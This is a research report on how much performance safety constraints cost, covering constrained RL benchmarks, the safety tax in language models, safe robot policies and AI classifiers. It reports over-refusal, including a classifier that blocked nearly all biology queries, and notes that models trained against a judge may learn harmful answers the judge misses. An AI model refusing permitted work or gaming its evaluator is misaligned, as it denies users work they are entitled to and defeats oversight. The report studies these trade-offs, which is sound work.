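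These comparisons let readers follow a single task across several code libraries. In PointGoal1, the Point robot drives to a series of goals among hazards. In the humanoid task, a simulated human body runs forwards under a speed limit. For each library, the table gives the highest average return among methods whose average cost was within the cost limit, as a share of PPO's return.

| Code | Constrained methods compared | PointGoal1 | Humanoid |
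|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | 3 | 66% | 7% |
| RL-Safety-Algorithms | 2 | 33% | 71% |
| SafePO, 2023 | 8 | 72% | 73% |
| OmniSafe | 16 | 76% | 73% |

On the humanoid task, most of the early loss in return came from the algorithms. PPO-Lagrangian kept 7% of PPO's return in OpenAI's 2019 code and 72% in SafePO, and it met the same safety limit both times. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older code, which OpenAI had tuned for Safety Gym's three robots and not for a humanoid.

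PointGoal1 shows much less progress. The best figure rose from 66% to 76%, but the first row compares three methods and the last compares 16, and the best of a larger group tends to score higher even if the methods are no better. The results are also noisy. OmniSafe's best method, TRPO with a PID-controlled multiplier, had a return of 19.24 with a standard deviation of 3.94.

The differences between libraries are more informative than the trend. On PointGoal1, TRPO-Lagrangian achieved 33% of PPO's return in RL-Safety-Algorithms, 65% in OpenAI's code and 72% in SafePO, with its average cost within the limit in all three. Someone who tested only RL-Safety-Algorithms would have attributed a two-thirds loss of return to the safety mechanism, although SafePO's version of the same algorithm lost 28%.

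Extending the table to 2026 is difficult. None of Spoor and colleagues' methods met the limit of 25 on PointGoal1. CRAX, the 2026 suite from Tomilin and colleagues, has a Point Goal task on which PPO-Lagrangian kept 94% of PPO's return while staying within the limit. However, the arena has walls, more goals and denser hazards, and agents train for 500 million steps, compared with 10 million for OmniSafe's. Tomilin and colleagues say that scores on this task can't be compared with published Safety-Gymnasium scores. Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium scores aren't strictly comparable either, because Ji and colleagues adjusted the Point and Car robots to reduce their oscillations.

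### Speed limits and buttons

On the speed-limit tasks, very different algorithms often get nearly the same return. Seven of OmniSafe's constrained methods returned between 1,640 and 1,720 with Hopper, a one-legged robot, and all seven met the limit. Spoor and colleagues later got 1,683 at the same limit. When so many methods get similar returns, they have probably reached the maximum the speed limit allows, and better algorithms won't recover much more.

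Results for the four-legged Ant are similar. OmniSafe's best agent within the limit returned 3,262, or 55% of PPO's return, and SafePO's best also kept 55%. Tomilin and colleagues built a close copy of this task in their own simulator and trained PPO-Lagrangian with ten seeds in each version, ending with returns near 3,000 in both. The humanoid keeps more of its return than Ant, probably because much of its reward is for staying upright, which a slow runner can also do.

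Even here, the size of the loss depends on the baseline. The best safe Hopper agent kept 73% of PPO's return but only 53% of the return of policy gradient, OmniSafe's simplest unconstrained algorithm. The baseline matters even more for Swimmer, a snake-like robot. OmniSafe compared its PPO with the versions in two other libraries, and the three returned 113, 38 and 274 on the same task. The best safe agent returned 91, which is 76% of PPO's return in OmniSafe's main results but only 33% of the highest figure.

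Constrained agents perform very poorly on the button tasks, in which the robot has to press one highlighted button while avoiding hazards, moving obstacles and all the other buttons. In Ji and colleagues' main comparison, no method that met the limit on safety cost kept more than 10% of PPO's return on any of the five button tasks. With the Racecar robot, none of the eight methods met the limit. Agents that scored well on these tasks did so by exceeding it. FOCOPS finds the best policy close to the current one and then fits the neural network to it. Its original code, for example, kept 70% of PPO's return on PointButton1, but its safety cost was 3.7 times the limit.

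OmniSafe got better results by ending each episode when its cost reaches the limit. TRPO with this rule returned 9.52 on PointButton1, 35% of PPO's return, at a cost of exactly 25. An operator could apply the same rule by switching the robot off when it reaches the limit, as long as a stationary robot is harmless, which may not be true on a floor with moving obstacles.

The button tasks probably don't require such large losses. On CarButton1, OmniSafe's best agent within the limit had a return of 4.47, compared with 17.51 for PPO. A person recording demonstrations for Papadopoulos and Vouros achieved 14.11 on the same task while trying to show safe behaviour. If those demonstrations met the limit and the two set-ups match, a safe policy can keep about 80% of PPO's return, though none of the tested algorithms has produced one that does.

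### Learning from camera images

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) presents six tasks built on the engine of the video game Doom. Each task has three levels, and the agent sees only first-person images. The researchers designed the tasks so that an agent can always avoid unsafe behavior. They trained every method for 500 million steps with five seeds.

In Remedy Rush, the agent collects health items and may pick up an average of at most five harmful ones per episode. On level 1, the best agent within the limit kept 75% of PPO's return. On level 3, which has periods of darkness and twice as many harmful items, the best kept 27%.

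Part of the level 3 loss is learning shortfall. PPO-PID (PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier) achieved a return of 6.65 when the researchers trained it on level 3 alone for 300 million steps. When they spread the same number of steps over the three levels in order, its return rose to 18.82, which is 35% of PPO's, and it still met the safety limit. In another task, colouring each object by type in the images raised PPO-PID's return by 21% at a similar safety cost, so some of the loss comes from difficulty identifying objects.

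Safety mechanisms sacrifice little or no return in Armament Burden, where the agent carries weapons to a delivery zone and incurs cost for carrying too much. On level 1, PPO-PID kept 93% of PPO's return. On level 2, an agent with a plain penalty returned 7.59, compared with PPO's 4.24, and incurred 6% of PPO's cost. Too heavy a load also slows the agent down, so avoiding cost can also help it work more efficiently. The loss is much larger in Precipice Plunge, where the agent earns reward for descending a cave and incurs cost when a fall injures it. On level 3, where the ledges move up and down, the best safe agent kept 11% of PPO's return.

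The measured performance loss can depend heavily on whether methods that slightly exceed the safety limit are counted. In Collateral Damage, an agent fires rockets at hostile targets and may kill at most five bystanders on average. The only method that met this limit on level 2 kept 12% of PPO's return. Two others kept 51% with an average of 5.12 bystanders killed. The loss is therefore 88% if the limit is applied strictly, or 49% if small overshoots are accepted as noise.

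Tomilin and colleagues also tested four methods on a version of CRAX that uses camera images. On three navigation tasks, every method got less reward from images than from the usual sensor readings and had more trouble staying within the limit. On the other five tasks, even unconstrained PPO learned nothing useful from images, so comparing it with a safe agent there would provide no information about safety.

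### CRAX in 2026

CRAX has eight tasks with three levels each, all with a cost limit of 25. Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe methods and unconstrained PPO, with ten seeds per task and level. In this selection of their results, costs are in brackets.

| Task and level | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | Best within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Push 1 | 64.5 (228) | 26.6 (18) | 64.3 (24), FOCOPS |
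| Point Push 3 | 49.5 (461) | 5.8 (25) | 40.8 (24), FOCOPS |
| Spider Lift 1 | 16.8 (60) | 15.5 (10) | 16.6 (12), P3O |
| Spider Lift 3 | 15.6 (136) | 0.0 (1) | 0.1 (1), P3O |
| Humanoid Velocity 1 | 5,376 (1,153) | 2,443 (12) | 2,443 (12), PPO-Lagrangian |
| Walker Pathway 3 | 11,025 (37) | 2,076 (15) | 4,303 (9), plain penalty |

As in 2019, the loss of return on Point Push 3, in which a robot pushes a block to a moving goal among hazards, depended on the algorithm. PPO-Lagrangian kept 12% of PPO's return, while FOCOPS kept 82% under the same limit, so the safety limit alone doesn't explain PPO-Lagrangian's loss. On level 1, where the goal stands still, FOCOPS reduced safety cost by 89% relative to PPO and gave up almost no return.

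PPO-Lagrangian was the most reliable method, meeting the limit in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and level. But it had the highest safe return in only two, compared with eight for P3O (which raises its penalty while the agent is over the limit) and six for FOCOPS. Many papers use PPO-Lagrangian as the standard safe agent, so their figures probably overstate the performance loss.

On level 1, P3O learned faster than PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-PID on five of eight tasks, but it also had the largest violations during training on all but one task. On Humanoid Velocity, its average overshoot during training was larger than the limit, although the trained agent stayed within it. Someone training a physical robot might reasonably prefer a slower method with smaller violations.

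In Spider Lift, a six-legged robot must walk without using certain legs. Level 3 restricts four of the six legs, and every method that met the cost limit earned almost no reward. These agents had a cost of about 1, far below the limit of 25, so the limit wasn't what kept their returns low. Running PPO on 17% of episodes and a nearly idle agent on the rest would also satisfy the limit, with an average return of about 2.7, which is still poor but far higher than that of any trained safe agent.

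The same method helps much more on Walker Pathway 3, where a two-legged robot must place its feet between hazards. The best safe agent kept 39% of PPO's return. Using PPO for 57% of episodes and that agent for 43% would give an average cost just under 25 and a return of about 8,100, or 74% of PPO's. This would remove more than half of the measured loss without further training, provided the owner only wants to limit the average cost.

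Some of the Point Goal results look odd. On level 2, FOCOPS stayed within the limit and returned 73.3, which is 244% of unconstrained PPO's 30.0. Two other safe methods also doubled PPO's return, while the rest fell below it. Either PPO learned this task very badly or something besides the safety mechanism differed between the runs, so the 244% shouldn't count as evidence that safety improves performance.

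Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian at limits of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced return by substantially more than loosening it from 25 to 35 raised it, which fits a concave trade-off curve.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* reports a similar pattern in tasks where an agent has to find a goal in one, two or three rooms with a cost limit of 5. With no hazards, every algorithm reached the goal. With hazards in two or three rooms, most algorithms had either high return and high cost or low return and low cost. The paper's own method, SafeDSR, combined high return with low cost, so the apparent trade-off came from the other algorithms. In one room, the older methods performed well enough, and two of them, both with PID-controlled multipliers, had higher returns than SafeDSR while staying within the cost limit.

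### Recorded data, bans and operations problems

Staying within the limit is harder in DSRL because agents learn only from recorded episodes and can't try an action to find out whether it is dangerous. Of the seven methods Wachi and colleagues compared, only PLS stayed within the limit on every task.

Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* that recordings never cover every situation, so agents tend to overrate actions missing from the data, and small violations can build up over a long run. Their method judges a recorded situation by the worst cost that follows within a set number of steps, and it deliberately underrates the reward of risky or unfamiliar actions. They report competitive returns on DSRL and a particular advantage in safety. A loss on DSRL includes the effect of missing data, so it can't be compared directly with a loss on Safety-Gymnasium.

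GUARD's results aren't directly comparable with the others for a different reason. Its cost limit is zero, so any contact with a hazard violates it. An agent that touches a hazard once in ten episodes would be well within Safety Gym's limit but would exceed GUARD's. A larger performance loss in GUARD may therefore reflect the stricter limit rather than a worse algorithm.

*SafeOR-Gym* replaces robot tasks with nine planning problems, such as scheduling power stations, blending fuels and restocking a supply chain. Its researchers tested several standard safe algorithms and found that some problems were tractable, while others exposed what they call fundamental limitations.

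The suite shows how much the measured loss depends on whether a designer counts a failure against the reward or as a safety cost. Failing to meet demand for electricity reduces the reward in the power-station problem but counts as a safety cost in the grid-expansion problem. An agent that prevents blackouts therefore improves its task score in the first problem and its safety score in the second.

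Several environments also repair impossible actions before carrying them out. In the factory-scheduling problems, part of the cost measures how far the agent's proposal was from a feasible one. The benchmark therefore counts some behaviour as unsafe even though a built-in shield corrects it before the plant acts. The reward in both power problems is the negative of total spending, so percentages of retained return would be misleading.

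In planning problems where future demand is known, standard optimisation software can often compute the best possible plan, or at least a bound on its return. That would give researchers an upper limit on safe return, which they lack for robot tasks.

### Limits, seeds and missing floors

The limit of 25 has no particular connection to harm. Safety Gym used it for episodes of 1,000 steps, and later suites kept it. CRAX applies it to episodes as short as 200 steps and as long as 2,000. If each unsafe step counts as 1 towards the limit, an agent can behave unsafely on 12.5% of steps in the shortest episodes and 1.25% in the longest. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy set HASARD's limits by experiment, to make the tasks challenging while leaving some margin for error. That is a sensible way to distinguish between algorithms, but not to decide how many bystander deaths are acceptable.

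Accidents in these simulations also do little harm to the agent. Safety Gym's hazard zones are circles on the floor that a robot can drive through without damage and keep earning reward. A real robot that hit something 25 times in one run would probably break or be switched off. When a single accident ends the task, unsafe behaviour also lowers the return, so these benchmarks may exaggerate the conflict between safety and performance.

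Most comparisons still use few random seeds. Safety Gym used three, and the 2026 papers *CSPO* and *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* each used five on eight tasks. In OmniSafe's results for PPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal1, the average cost is 25.80 with a standard deviation of 34.99, so whether the method counts as safe on that task is close to random.

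None of these suites specifies a performance floor, but the CRAX results can be used to estimate roughly what a floor would change. One possible test requires an agent to keep its average cost within the limit and earn at least half of PPO's average return. In Tomilin and colleagues' published figures, at least one agent passes this test in seven of the eight tasks on level 1, seven on level 2 and four on level 3. One of the level 3 passes depends on the odd Point Goal scores. Counting only PPO-Lagrangian, the totals are four, three and one.

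## Language models and robots trained with reinforcement learning

The agents so far were mostly small networks trained from scratch, with costs counted by a hand-written rule, but performance loss can be measured the same way for large pretrained models. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* treats text generation as a constrained Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, an action adds the next token (a word or part of one), the reward measures helpfulness, and each kind of harm, such as toxicity, has its own cost limit. In experiments, researchers usually measure task accuracy or success instead of return, and the share of harmful answers or the number of collisions instead of cost.

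The reference policy is either the model before safety training or a copy trained for helpfulness or task success alone. The choice matters when safety and task training happen together. If the task training adds 10 points of accuracy and the safety constraint removes 4, the finished model scores 6 points higher than the original but 4 points lower than the copy trained without the constraint, and only the second comparison measures the loss due to safety.

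### Alignment tax and safety tax

Researchers who work on language models call the loss a tax. The alignment tax is the ability a model loses when developers train it to behave as people want. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces its study to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. The safety tax is the part that comes from safety training, although many papers use the two terms interchangeably. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. In this report's notation, the definition amounts to

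$$
\text{safety tax}=\max\big(0,\;J_r(\theta_0)-J_r(\theta)\big)
$$

where *J_r* is reasoning performance, θ₀ is the model before safety training and θ is the model afterwards. This is the performance loss with gains counted as zero, which causes trouble in averages. If safety training changes nothing but each benchmark score has random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points in the difference, the average tax over many benchmarks will be about 0.8 points.

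*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a sacrifice that safety fine-tuning "inevitably" causes. Whether the sacrifice is inevitable should be tested by experiment rather than built into the definition, and several of the results below contradict the claim that it is.

### Safe RLHF

Developers commonly train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and mark each answer as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, while the harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost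 model. The language model then maximised average reward under a limit on average cost, using an adjustable Lagrange multiplier to enforce the limit.

"Safe RLHF" fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, in three rounds. The share of answers that people flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness, which on the usual Elo scale means they would prefer its answer about 89% of the time.

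The comparison with Alpaca-7B doesn't show that safety training caused no loss of helpfulness, because Alpaca-7B had not been through this reinforcement learning. The paper's closest substitute for a model trained the same way for helpfulness alone is a sweep over seven fixed penalty weights, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less improved helpfulness but reduced harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more did the reverse. At weights of 1 and 2, both improved, but by less than with the adjustable multiplier, so part of the loss at these moderate weights came from the training method.

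Dai and colleagues first required every answer to meet the limit, then applied the limit to the average across answers because the strict version was hard to train. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a later method, HC-RLHF, replaces the limit on the average with a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence.

### How much reasoning did safety training remove?

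The phrase "safety tax" comes from *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned three reasoning models, all built on the same 32-billion-parameter base, for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers. They used two datasets. Answers in DirectRefusal had a short, fixed chain of thought followed by a refusal, while those in a sample of SafeChain had long chains of thought. The table shows accuracy on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, with the percentage of harmful answers in brackets.

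| Model | Before safety training | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 (60.4) | 35.4 (0.8) | 51.5 (30.8) |
| DeepSeek32B | 55.6 (50.7) | 40.4 (6.3) | 54.5 (42.1) |
| LIMO32B | 49.5 (29.5) | 34.8 (1.2) | 41.4 (30.5) |

s1.1-32B's average score on GPQA and two mathematics tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5% with DirectRefusal and to 56.3% with SafeChain. The DirectRefusal score is lower than the 40.8% that the base model scored before it was trained to reason.

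Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their safety training was supervised fine-tuning, not constrained reinforcement learning. It had no cost limit and did not reward the model for continuing to reason well. The drops therefore show the effect of this training method, and probably overstate the loss that a safety requirement makes necessary.

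LIMO32B lost 8 points of accuracy when trained on SafeChain and became no safer, so greater safety can't explain any of the loss. DeepSeek32B lost only 1 point with the same data (two questions out of 198), though 42% of its answers were still harmful. Huang and colleagues suggest that SafeChain lowered accuracy less here because a related DeepSeek model had written the data, so the text resembled DeepSeek32B's own output. DirectRefusal's thousand examples all have the same brief chain of thought, which may have taught the models to reason less about everything.

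Other researchers have tried to change the training procedure. *Distribution-Grounded Refinement* describes a method that freezes, during safety training, the parameters most important for reasoning. *SAVeR²* replaces part of the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on several rewards that can be checked automatically.

The order can also be reversed, by starting with a safe model and measuring how much safety it loses as it learns to reason. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, studied reinforcement learning that rewards only verifiably correct answers, such as the right number in a mathematics problem. For a single prompt, they bound the change in safety by

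$$
\big|\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[s]-\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[s]\big|\;\le\;\frac{|\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(s,w)|}{\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[w]},\qquad w=e^{g/\beta}
$$

where π₀ is the starting model, π\* is the best policy after training, *s* and *g* are the probabilities that a given line of reasoning ends safely and correctly, and β sets how strongly training discourages departures from π₀. If correct lines of reasoning are no more or less safe than incorrect ones, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

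The theorem's bound treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on mathematics can change its replies to dangerous requests. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem. Cho and colleagues report that models trained with reinforcement learning became better at reasoning while their safety on five sets of harmful prompts held steady or improved. By contrast, Huang and colleagues found that the s1.1-32B model's rate of harmful answers rose from 17% to 60% after it learned to reason by imitating worked examples.

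### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. SafeVLA (2025) fine-tunes such models with a Lagrangian version of PPO. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that SafeVLA lowered safety costs on simulated household tasks and maintained task success.

*SafeDojo* (2026) compares methods that all start from the same model, which was trained to imitate collision-free demonstrations. A simulated robot arm performs 16 tasks with obstacles near the target object. SafeDojo's method trains the robot inside a learned video model that predicts what the camera would see, and uses a Lagrange multiplier to limit the predicted risk of contact. WMPO also trains in a video model, but only for task success.

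| Method | Tasks completed | Completed with no collision | Completions that involved a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.1% | 39.0% | 25% |
| PPO, task reward only | 54.1% | 39.9% | 26% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 17% |
| WMPO, task reward only | 60.6% | 44.9% | 26% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 17% |
| Starting model with AEGIS filter | 32.4% | 28.5% | 12% |

SafeVLA shows no performance loss relative to PPO on average, but completion fell from 49% to 38% on the four longest tasks and rose by 6 points in two of the other three task groups. SafeDojo completed more tasks than WMPO, but the two methods differ in more than the constraint, so the comparison doesn't isolate the constraint's effect. SafeDojo also beat SafeVLA by 8 points on collision-free completion, almost entirely because it completed more tasks, since the share of completions with a collision was the same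 for both.

Safety probably reduces performance so little here because collisions also make the task harder to complete. The *SafeDojo* paper points out that a careless shortcut can block the arm, loosen its grip or knock the target out of place. On one task, the starting value of the multiplier mattered far more than any difference between the trained methods in the table. The robot completed 46% of attempts with a value of 0.1, 74% with 0.2 and 36% with 0.6. The researchers adopted 0.2, and that task is one of the 16 in the comparison, so tuning may explain part of SafeDojo's lead.

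AEGIS is a shield that adjusts the robot's actions to keep it away from obstacles. It cut completion by 20 points, and even collision-free completion fell, although *VLSA* (2025), which introduced AEGIS, had reported gains in both safety and task success. Filters of this type need accurate geometry and camera calibration, according to *SafeDojo*, so the same shield can improve results in one laboratory and badly reduce performance in another. In *SafeLoop* (2026), a wrapper that rolls the robot back when it detects risk reduced hazards involving the robot's body from 22.9% to 5.7% over 24 simulated tasks, while success barely changed, from 67.7% to 68.2%.

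Comparing success rates can be misleading when the definition of success includes safety. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) reports that, on a household navigation task, safety training raised the success rate from 0.45 to 0.59 with SafeVLA and to 0.68 with the paper's own method. But it counts an episode as a success only if the robot reaches the goal without a violation, so the unconstrained robot may have reached the goal more often than either of the others. The paper calls the unconstrained robot an upper bound on task performance, which it can't be on this measure.

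The ablation on a small wheeled robot reveals more about what causes the performance loss. Both versions used the same learned estimate of danger. One subtracted a penalty based on that estimate throughout training, while the other ignored task reward in states judged unsafe and ignored safety everywhere else. The second had more safe successes (0.54 against 0.33) and a slightly lower cost, so the first version's shortfall came from how it applied the estimate.

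Telling a robot's controller what to avoid is less dependable. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) gave language models a safety rule in words and a library of ready-made skills. The agents followed the rule mostly when none of the skills fitted and they had to plan the movement themselves. A stronger model didn't solve the problem, since the least safe combination in the comparison used GPT-6-Astra.

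### Over-refusal and other losses that accuracy misses

A language model that refuses every request has a harm score of zero, much like a robot that never leaves its starting point. Refusing harmless requests, known as over-refusal, is therefore a performance loss. Ordinary exams barely detect it because few of their questions look dangerous, so measuring it requires a separate set of harmless requests, preferably including some that resemble harmful ones.

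The size of the loss depends on what happens after a safeguard intercepts a request. Suppose a model handles 90% of harmless requests well and a safeguard intercepts 5% of them. Overall success falls by 4.5 percentage points if the intercepted requests go unanswered, but by only 0.75 points if a weaker model with a 75% success rate answers them. For a user whose every request is intercepted, the losses are 90 and 15 points.

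Large models also have many abilities to measure, whereas a simulated robot typically has a single return. The trustworthiness survey cites work by Lin and colleagues in which RLHF reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. A developer who cares about all of these needs a minimum acceptable score for each. With ten independent tests at 90% power, a model that is good enough at every ability passes all ten only about 35% of the time.

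Harm is harder to measure than collisions because another model usually does the scoring. Dai and colleagues' combined cost model classified answers as safe or unsafe with 86% accuracy. If a judge mislabeled safe and harmful answers equally often at that accuracy, it would label 14% of a perfectly safe model's answers harmful and shrink every measured safety gain by 28%. A model trained against a judge may also learn to give harmful answers that the judge misses, so it helps that the 2.45% figure for Safe RLHF came from human evaluators.

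The scorer can also change task performance. Tayal and Nambi trained their robots on danger ratings that a vision-language model gave to each camera frame. When they replaced the ratings with a binary collision signal, the wheeled robot's safe success fell from 0.54 to 0.31, even though its safety cost also fell. On an object-fetching task, however, safe success was higher with the binary signal than with the ratings (0.60 against 0.49).

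### What developers have accepted

Some developers publish figures for the loss they tolerate. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect potentially dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company said that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It also offered selected users Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted.

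The average loss doesn't show which users are affected. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that one tester, Vals AI, saw refusals on nearly every biology and cybersecurity question and on about 35% of tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Vals AI published two scores, one that accepted the weaker model's answers and one that counted each refusal as a failure. Reporting both is good practice because the first measures what a user receives and the second measures what Fable 5 itself delivers.

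Over-refusal has to be measured on the whole system, including any classifier that intercepts requests. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in areas such as its usage policy and user wellbeing, but those results cover only the models themselves.

Anthropic reported that refusals on real traffic were "not statistically significantly higher" with an earlier classifier system than without it. As with returns, an upper confidence bound on the increase would be more informative. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that a successor had an absolute refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic and used one-fortieth of the computation of a baseline classifier.

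In August 2026, Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. It said the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research requests, but did not report how often it misses them. Without that rate, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from greater accuracy rather than looser screening.
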